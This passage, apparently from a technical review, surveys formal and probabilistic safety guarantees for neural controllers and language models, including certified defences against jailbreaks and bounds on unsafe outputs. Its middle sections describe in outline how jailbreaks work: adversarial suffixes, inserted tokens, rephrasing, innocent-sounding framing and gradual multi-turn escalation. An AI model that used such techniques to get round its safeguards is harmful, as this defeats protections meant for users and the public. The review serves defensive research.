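Another case is more worrying because the system caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the own aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already clear of its path. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, going by the starting positions that Bak and Tran give. Instead, the system advised a long series of right turns that brought the own aircraft back into the intruder's path, and a minute later they were 254 feet apart.

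A third collision, after more than two and a half minutes, probably came from how the network's input represents direction. Shortly before the collision, the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the input jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the advice switched from weak left to strong right.

Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the own aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the proof succeeded after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof covers little of normal flying, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners usually cruise. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found another collision in the original system.

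The successful proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs. The original networks could behave differently somewhere inside a cell, so their safety at these speeds remains unproved. The search checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to the time in between.

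### What 1.5 million simulations miss

Developers tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. Bak and Tran simulated the same number under their own ideal assumptions, drawing the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. They repeated this a hundred times for each of two situations.

When both aircraft were at the same height throughout, a batch had 17 collisions on average, so simulation would have revealed that the system was unsafe. When the aircraft were still approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million simulations. At least 93 of the hundred batches therefore had none, and a developer who ran just one batch would most likely have seen no collisions.

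The simulations were also misleading about where the danger lies. In the equal-height simulations that ended in collision, the own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second and the intruder never flew slower than 928. The backward search found equal-height collisions in which the own aircraft flew at 882 feet per second and, in another encounter, the intruder flew at 390. From the simulations alone, a developer might have concluded that limiting the speed of nearby aircraft would prevent these collisions.

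Simulations estimate how often collisions would happen in realistic traffic, which the search doesn't do. A counterexample shows that a collision is possible, but not whether it would happen once a month or once in a thousand years.

### A single-run property that lasts forever

An open-loop property can guarantee safety over time if it is chosen for that purpose. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from rules that provably keep a system safe as long as the controller follows them. An ordinary verifier then only has to show that the network never breaks the rules. For a related system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the regions with counterexamples in others.

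*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to dose the antibiotic vancomycin, then proves that the drug's concentration never exceeds a toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

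The proof rests on one property of the network. If the current concentration is c, then the dose must satisfy

c + (highest concentration the new dose alone would cause) ≤ limit.

If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, for example, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. Earlier doses have already peaked by then, so their contribution can only fall, and the total stays at or below 20 until the next dose. The same argument applies to every later dose. A verifier checked the property for every concentration up to the limit and every patient within set ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, checked the reasoning about repeated doses.

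A controller that gave almost no drug would pass the same test, so the proof doesn't show that the treatment works. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and they trained it on synthetic data.

The proof also depends on a simplified model of the body, which treats it as a single container from which the drug disappears at a rate proportional to its concentration. More accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug and absorb it gradually, but doctors treat severe infections with vancomycin through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. A drip can produce a higher peak than a swallowed dose of the same size, so the guarantee would not apply to a drip without a new model.

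### Proving AI systems safe relative to a model of the world

Every closed-loop proof needs such a model. Bak and Tran's consists of equations for two aircraft, and Sirman and colleagues' describes a drug in the blood. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their proposal has three components:

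- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory later cut the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

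Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator trained from data ranks near the bottom if nobody can inspect it. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people can't write accurate models of an economy or an ecosystem by hand, and suggest that AI systems could help write them in a form people can read.

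Critics object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. For example, engineers have proved that the software of a Mars lander is free of certain faults, but not that the lander will land safely. Many of the worst risks from AI also involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating its effects on a whole body over years, starting from detailed knowledge of that body's state. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a user would still have to check that their machine matches the one in the proof.

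Supporters of the proposal reply that useful specifications can be much narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will not make any pathogen on a list of known ones, and this proof would not require simulating a body. This seems right for that example, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection about complexity. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 94% after 60 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The proof doesn't establish ε, so someone has to estimate it from observations, which is hard when failures are rare or conditions change.

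Their next reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that the world is predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The aircraft case supports this, because Bak and Tran list their assumptions and a reader can see that the proof for fast aircraft doesn't apply if the intruder turns. The collisions they found are also stronger evidence than their proof, because the system failed even under assumptions that favoured it.

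The same case shows how hard it is to choose the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where a model can't predict people, it should allow a set of possible behaviours and the proof should cover them all. But Bak and Tran note that if the intruder can fly in any way and is faster than the own aircraft, it can always force a collision, so no controller is provably safe. The model has to exclude some behaviour to make a proof possible, and the proof then doesn't cover a pilot who behaves that way.

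### Work on closed-loop proofs in 2026

Two of the proposal's co-authors, Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett, also contributed to closed-loop methods published in 2026. Abate co-wrote *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program for repairing controllers that fail verification. A state can look safe when it is already too late to act, as when a car approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The program therefore follows the possible states forward until it finds a danger, then steps back to a moment when a different action would still have helped. It changes the controller only in the cells involved and verifies the result again.

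These controllers round their own inputs, so the proof applies to the controller as it would run, whereas Bak and Tran's rounded networks differed from the original ones. The method also covers the time between control steps. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers for three simulated tasks: keeping a distance in traffic, docking, and driving a car.

Barrett worked with Akinwande and colleagues, whose program combines forward and backward analysis for networks that steer nonlinear systems, without rounding the inputs. In a third project, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov produced a proof of stability while training a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone (*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, 2026). The drone's state consists of ten numbers, and training took less than ten minutes.

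In all of these projects, the world model is a set of equations for a small physical system. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to be very detailed. They mention instead requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

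## What can be certified about a language model when its prompt is altered?

Language models usually refuse openly harmful requests, but people can often get around the refusal by altering the prompt, which is called jailbreaking. Researchers have worked on certificates that would show that if a system refuses a request, or a filter detects it, the same happens after any alteration of a stated kind. This guarantee is much narrower than a proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

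### Why small changes are hard to define for text

Text has no equivalent of the small neighbourhoods that image certificates cover, because it consists of separate tokens with nothing in between. In the request "Write an insulting poem about my neighbour", replacing "insulting" with "friendly" changes one word and makes the request harmless. "Compose some cruel verses on the man next door" is the same request in almost entirely different words. Measured by the number of changed tokens, the harmless request is closer to the original than the harmful paraphrase is.

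In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated by hand how many tokens someone would have to change to remove the harmful meaning from each of 50 requests. The average was about three.

Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. The added text can be longer than the request itself and doesn't have to escape human notice, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Researchers have therefore studied several sets of changes: tokens added at the end, tokens inserted elsewhere, a limited number of replaced tokens or characters, and regions in the space of a network's internal vectors. How much protection a certificate gives depends heavily on whether its set includes rephrasing, because anyone can rephrase a request without special tools.

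### Erase and check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a program that labels prompts as harmful or safe, much like the judges Lamb and colleagues studied. To protect against added endings of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

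If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 versions the system checks is the original request. If the filter detects the original, the system therefore rejects the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. The system's detection rate on altered requests is thus at least the filter's detection rate on the originals. This proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the filter can be a network of any size.

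Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests in its test set. These figures are also the certified detection rates. Without the erasing step, an automated search found endings that made the DistilBERT filter miss every request, so the guarantee rules out a real failure. By the rule for rare failures, 120 successes show with 95% confidence only that the filter misses fewer than about 2.5% of similar requests.

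A filter that rejects everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate is useful only alongside the filter's accuracy on safe prompts. When set to handle endings of up to 20 tokens, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Each shortened version of a prompt that it checks is another chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless, but a filter might flag "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

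The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows this number for an altered prompt of 40 tokens, of which the attacker added up to 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 620 billion |

DistilBERT is fast enough to make checking for a block of tokens practical. For blocks of up to 30 tokens, the check took about 0.3 seconds per prompt, and the system still accepted 98% of safe prompts. Checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

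Erase-and-check doesn't cover rephrasing. It works because the original request is still present in the altered prompt, and erasing tokens can't turn "cruel verses on the man next door" back into "an insulting poem about my neighbour". The filter may well detect the new wording, and the guarantee then applies to that wording. But an attacker who finds a wording that the filter misses doesn't need to add any tokens. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

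The guarantee can also be too strong, because erase-and-check must reject a prompt even when an added ending makes the request harmless. Chen and colleagues point out that an ending can do this, for instance, by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

### Voting over masked copies

Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing, the method of voting over noisy copies of an image, to handle replaced tokens. They use random masks instead of Gaussian noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides a random share of the user's tokens from the model in each copy of the prompt, but always leaves the developer's instructions visible. The system then takes a majority vote between refusing and complying.

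Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. A copy that hides all of them is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so its vote doesn't change. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all r tokens. In the worst case, every other copy that voted to refuse now votes to comply, so

share of refusals after the attack ≥ share before − (1 − ρ).

To keep a majority in this worst case, ρ has to be above 1/2. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, it hides a given token only 30% of the time. ρ is then 0.3 for a single replaced token, so the method can't certify even one replacement.

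Yet Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% and report a median certified radius of 8 tokens. The discrepancy comes from an algebraic error. Their proof correctly requires the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but their theorem and program require only 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the correct threshold is 1.4, which is impossible to exceed because the gap is at most 1, while the mistaken threshold is 0.4, which is easily met. Their paper also describes a model that shows why the weaker condition fails. The model refuses unless it sees a certain trigger word, so all copies vote to refuse before the attack. After one replacement inserts the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and vote to comply.

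The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof could support. The second column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test with four answer options per question, when the model is given only the tokens that were kept.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy on MMLU | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
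| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

A valid certificate for six replaced tokens would therefore leave a model that does little better than guessing.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded, and the mistake doesn't affect those results. With 70% of tokens kept, the success rate of an automated search for harmful endings fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from around 70% to 1.5% or less. These are good results against three attacks, but they don't bound what a better attack could do. Random votes also make it hard for an attack program to measure its progress. Chen and colleagues built an attack that broke nearly all the non-random defences they tried, yet more than 60% of requests were still refused when the defence was random. They regard such figures as too optimistic, because the attack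 was allowed 20 added tokens, enough to change what a request means.

### A certificate for two tokens

Chen and colleagues smooth a separate detector instead of the model that answers, so masking doesn't make the answers worse. They obtain a valid certificate by giving up the majority vote. The smoothed detector reports a prompt as harmful if the underlying detector flags more than about one in 22,000 masked copies of the prompt.

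With this threshold, a guarantee needs only a few unaffected copies. If each token has a 10% chance of being masked, 1% of copies hide both of two replaced tokens. If the detector flags 99.5% of the original's copies, it must therefore flag at least 0.5% of the altered prompt's copies, far above the threshold. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold and rejects a prompt if even one version is flagged.

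With the language model GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens for masking and 2.02 for replacing tokens at random. Certifying each request took a million altered copies of it. The radius can't be much larger for requests this short, because changing about three tokens can make them harmless.

The low threshold raises the risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using a set of harmless prompts, but didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50% in six test cases, the average radius fell to zero. This was unavoidable because a single replaced token stays visible in 90% of copies.

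A radius of two tokens covers some rewording, such as "nasty" for "insulting", but not a request written afresh.

### Certificates that assume attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once some number k of its characters change.

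*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter language models. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate didn't drop to zero. In one fitted curve, the rate was 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off at about 4%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, about ten copies of the prompt are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

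This assumption is more realistic, but ε has to come from measurements on known attacks. A new attack may be much less fragile, and the proof doesn't rule that out. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that attacks which reword the request need a larger k than attacks which add gibberish. This makes sense, because a naturally worded request usually still works with a few typing errors. The certificate covers rephrasing only if someone has measured how fragile the rephrased requests are.

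### Regions of meaning

Networks tend to represent texts with similar meanings by similar vectors, so a region of vectors might cover many wordings of a request. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* with three classifiers built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a prompt into a vector, computes a score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and compares the score with a threshold. The researchers took the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts, drew boxes around them and looked for the lowest score in each box. The lowest score is easy to find because each entry can be set separately to the value that lowers the score most.

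No classifier passed, whether the test used one box or several. Some of the failures may not correspond to any real prompt, since a box also contains vectors that no text produces. But the classifiers gave some of the 10,000 toxic prompts scores of 0.07 or less, well below the threshold, and a box that contains one of those prompts can't pass. Running the classifiers on the prompts would have revealed the same mistakes.

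Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would detect. At the normal threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions and are not bounds on the share of real prompts detected.

Even a successful proof wouldn't have covered rephrasing, because it would concern only the classifier's last step, and nobody has proved that a rephrased request produces a vector inside the region. For Llama, a single box around 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a paper on a fast prompt filter, reports that an innocent-sounding framing moves a harmful prompt's vector towards those of harmless prompts.

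Another option is to allow any prompt and bound the output instead, as *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) does for answers outside a permitted subject.

### Conversations

If a model's answer on each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, whatever happened on earlier turns, then 20 answers in a row are all safe with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 0.36. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns, uses a simpler bound that adds up the risks. Here, the bound on the probability of at least one unsafe answer is 20 × 5% = 100%, which is vacuous. To guarantee a 90% chance that all 20 answers are safe, the probability for each turn would have to be about 0.995.

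Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to prove a better bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They represent a conversation as a point in a space with a safe and an unsafe region. Safety persistence means that each turn has probability at least β of both keeping the conversation safe and preserving a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. If this holds, the probability of staying safe for k turns is at least β^k. The ordinary bound is p^k, where p is the lowest probability of staying safe on any one turn, so persistence would help if β were larger than p.

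But β can't be larger than p, because staying safe and keeping one's distance can't be more likely than staying safe. If p is 0.95, β is at most 0.95, and the guarantee for 20 turns is again no better than 0.36. For Llama 2, Liu and colleagues report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78, which is possible only because the two were estimated separately.

They also sort conversations into groups, called modes, and bound the risk of a turn that stays in a mode separately from the risk of a turn that moves to another. In their example, a turn is safe with probability 0.98 within a mode and 0.7 during a move. With three moves in 20 turns, the bound on the probability that every turn is safe is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 0.24, compared with 0.12 for a constant 0.9 per turn. The improvement depends on the attacker being unable to force more moves. If every turn could be a move, the bound would be 0.7^20, which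 is less than 0.001.

The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the share of test conversations that stayed safe as the requests became gradually more harmful.

| Model | Turns | Ordinary bound | Bound with modes and persistence | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
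| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The figures in the table are estimates rather than certificates, because even these modest gains rest on assumptions that Liu and colleagues could not check. Persistence has to hold in every safe conversation and against every permitted attack, but they estimated it from 100 samples per mode, which show typical rather than worst-case behaviour. Even if all 100 samples had been safe, they would have supported a bound of only about 0.55 over 20 turns. They also give conditions that would imply persistence, but acknowledge that these often make the bound vacuous in practice. They found the modes by grouping safe conversations, and an attacker may steer towards conversations unlike any of those.

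The formal guarantee also covers only changes of up to five characters to each reference message. It excludes rephrasing, as well as the gradual escalation that Liu and colleagues used in their tests. Measured safety was always above the bound, but this is weak evidence for the method, since a bound of 0.02 is hard to violate.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) emphasises that some conversations become harmful even though every exchange is acceptable. Certifying each turn separately can't rule this out. A filter could read the whole conversation as one long prompt, but an attacker could then add entire messages. Erase-and-check would need about 875,000 checks to protect a 2,000-token conversation against one inserted block of up to 500 tokens, and its guarantee still wouldn't cover a rephrased request.

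## Can the probability of an unsafe output be bounded?

A certificate for a prompt filter doesn't limit what the language model writes once a prompt gets through. Most chatbots can't be guaranteed never to write anything unsafe, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability at each step. If the system samples from these probabilities, it can produce any text, including an unsafe one. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some texts impossible, but not necessarily every unsafe one. A guarantee can still hold if it only requires the probability of an unsafe output to be below some number.

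### Counting outputs or sampling them

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in principle we could add up the probabilities of all the unsafe texts. But there are too many texts for any computer to go through. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^83 texts of 16 tokens (barely enough for an email address) and more than 10^660 texts of 128 tokens.

The alternative is to sample answers and count the unsafe ones, but a small sample establishes little. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. A budget of 1,000 tokens allowed about a dozen answers, none of them harmful. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the probability of a harmful answer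 is then 0 to 26.4%, with 95% confidence. More harmless answers would lower the upper limit, roughly in line with the 3/n rule for rare failures, but the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

It can take thousands of samples for an unsafe output to appear. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Phi-4 always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one answer was harmful for 27.1% of the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

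### Exact bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling error by exploring the most likely answers systematically. It builds a tree of possible answers to one prompt. Running the model once on an unfinished answer gives the probability of every possible next token. At each step, the program takes the most likely unresolved answer and extends it if it is unfinished, or applies a yes/no safety test if it is finished.

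At any moment, the total probability of 1 is split among answers that have passed the test, answers that have failed it, and everything still unresolved. The probability of an unsafe answer is at least the failed share and at most the failed and unresolved shares combined.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that turns requests into computer commands. A user asks it to list all files, and the test fails any command that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the name of a password file. The first run gives "ls" a probability of 60%, "echo" 15%, "rm" 12% and "chmod" 5%. After eight runs, answers with a total probability of 58% have passed, and one answer, "rm -rf /home", with a probability of 9%, has failed. The other 33% is unresolved, so the probability of an unsafe command is between 9% and 42%. These limits are certain, so they need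 no confidence level.

The program can improve these limits by failing a command as soon as "rm" appears, since the command stays unsafe whatever follows. The full 12% for "rm" and 5% for "chmod" then count as unsafe, and the lower limit rises to 17% after only five runs. This shortcut works only if later text can't undo a violation. Without it, the method works with any test that depends only on the finished answer and always gives the same result for the same text, such as a keyword search, a code analyser or a trained classifier.

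### How tight are the bounds?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak email addresses, write insecure code or write toxic text. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt pressing the model to comply. Answers could be up to 16 tokens long for the email task and 32 for the others. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if they can prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is above 10%, "safe" if they can prove that it is at most 10%, and "open" otherwise. The table gives the average bounds on that probability and the number of prompts of each kind, out of 300 per task.

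| Model | Leaked address | Risky / safe / open | Toxic text | Risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 153 / 147 / 0 | 9.2–31.6% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 145 / 151 / 4 | 68.3–96.9% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 162 / 86 / 52 | 60.6–99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 157 / 124 / 19 | 21.4–43.4% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
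| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 151 / 133 / 16 | 76.3–97.8% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The bounds on leaks are tight because each model puts most of its probability on a few addresses. A toxic sentence can continue in many ways, each unlikely, which leaves much of the probability unresolved.

More computation narrows the gap between the two limits only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the average gap was 39 percentage points when the program resolved every answer with a probability above 1%. It fell to 25 points at 0.1% and 15 points at 0.01%, and each step took over five times as many runs of the model. If that trend continued, narrowing the gap to one point would take around 100 million runs per prompt, even for answers of only 32 tokens. BEAVER can therefore prove that a model often misbehaves on a prompt, but for varied text it has no practical way to prove that the model misbehaves less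 than once in a million answers. Its "safe" label also allows a prompt that produces a leak 9% of the time.

These results apply to sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. Deployed systems often favour likely tokens more strongly, which leaves fewer answers to check. With one such setting, the average gap for Qwen3-4B on insecure code fell to about one point, and the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9. But a certificate for one setting doesn't cover another, and anyone who has the model's weights can change the setting.

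Some models reason at length before answering, and their reasoning is far too long to explore in this way, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 samples of reasoning contained draft code that passed the security test, yet in 80 of these cases the answer was provably risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the insecure code would have gone.

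### From single prompts to a distribution

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to any other, so Wadhwa and colleagues combine these bounds with sampling. They draw 300 prompts at random from a fixed distribution, run BEAVER on each and count the ones it proves risky. The count gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the distribution that BEAVER would prove risky. The confidence level accounts only for the random choice of prompts, because the bound for each prompt is certain.

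For leaked addresses, between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts were risky, depending on the model. So for each of the five models, we can be 95% confident that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in this distribution are risky. To be 95% confident that the bound holds for all five models at once, we have to lower it to about 41%.

This result certifies risk but can't support a safety claim, because the upper end of the interval doesn't limit the share of risky prompts. Some of the open prompts may be risky too. A safety claim would have to count the prompts that BEAVER proved safe. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 147 prompts safe and left none open, so the same formula shows that at least 43% of contexts have a leak probability of at most 10%. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved only one prompt in 300 safe, so the formula gives almost no guarantee of safety.

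The 42% also depends on how Wadhwa and colleagues built the distribution. It contains 50 requests, each with 200 versions of a system prompt that presents the task as repairing a damaged database. Each request lists five people with their email addresses at one provider, then asks for a sixth person's address. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence. Some of the addresses closely follow the person's name, so a model may be able to guess them. The certificate proves that the models often output real addresses in this setting, but not that the models memorised them.

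### Searching for rare harm

Nazeri and colleagues also search a tree of answers, but for harmful ones. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the tested model's internal vectors on the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours unfinished answers that are likely and close to that direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

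The sum is a valid lower bound even if the direction is misleading, because a poor search only misses harmful answers. The proof requires that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation is too. This always holds when harm is defined by a list of forbidden words, but it may fail when a judge evaluates meaning, since a text can state a dangerous falsehood and then correct it. If it fails, the program may count answers that end up harmless, and the sum may exceed the true probability.

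With a budget at or near the 1,000 tokens that gave a sampling interval of 0 to 26.4%, the search proved that Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was at least about 3 × 10^−14. This bound is sound but nearly vacuous. At that rate, if a billion people a day sent this exact prompt, there would be one harmful answer in about 90 years. For Llama 3.2 3B and a similar prompt, the lower bound was about 4 × 10^−7, while the upper limit from sampling was 5.2%. Nazeri and colleagues thus prove that harmful answers are possible, but the range left for Llama's true rate spans five orders of magnitude.

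Nazeri and colleagues' search cannot prove a prompt safe, because it gives no upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of it and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, it proved 20 risky, while BEAVER proved 47. The comparison favors BEAVER, because exploring the most likely answers first is a good way to pass a 10% threshold. Nazeri and colleagues were looking for much rarer events.

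### A guarantee on average risk

An upper bound on average risk is easier to obtain. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a conformal method, which turns results on a calibration sample into a guarantee for new cases from the same distribution. The system writes an answer one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time. A guardrail model, much like a safety judge, scores the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the last claim and samples another.

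Kang and colleagues certify the system by running it on calibration prompts, averaging the guardrail's risk scores and adding an allowance for sampling error. The result is essentially a held-out test bound with the guardrail's score as the loss. It requires no access to the language model's weights and places no limit on the length of the answers.

The proof bounds only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if each new answer's risk were below the bound with high probability. Suppose the system gives an unsafe answer, with a risk of 1, on 5% of prompts and a harmless answer on the rest. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the bound at 99% confidence would be about 7%. This correctly bounds the average risk of 5%, but each unsafe answer still has a risk of 1.

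Kang and colleagues also state that removing unsafe claims in this way leaves the relative probabilities of the safe answers unchanged. They assume that an answer with an unsafe beginning is always unsafe, but even then the theorem seems to be wrong. Suppose the original model begins its answers equally often with A or B, both harmless, and the next claim is always safe after A but only 10% of the time after B. About 91% of the original model's safe answers then begin with A. The new system keeps the first claim and resamples only the second, so 50% of its answers begin with A. The bound on average risk doesn't depend on this theorem, but openings that usually lead to harm may be more common in the system's answers than in the original model's safe answers.

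Kang and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of harmful requests, with endings added to get past the model's refusals. Every configuration they certified for an average risk of at most 10% stayed below that level. They acknowledge that new kinds of queries or attacks could invalidate the guarantee.

### Estimates reach further than bounds

Estimates carry no confidence guarantee, which lets them address much rarer events.

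In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability for each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, which predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

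The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is too often for a 95% upper bound but much less often than for a simpler method, whose forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. They did not study changes in the kinds of queries, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

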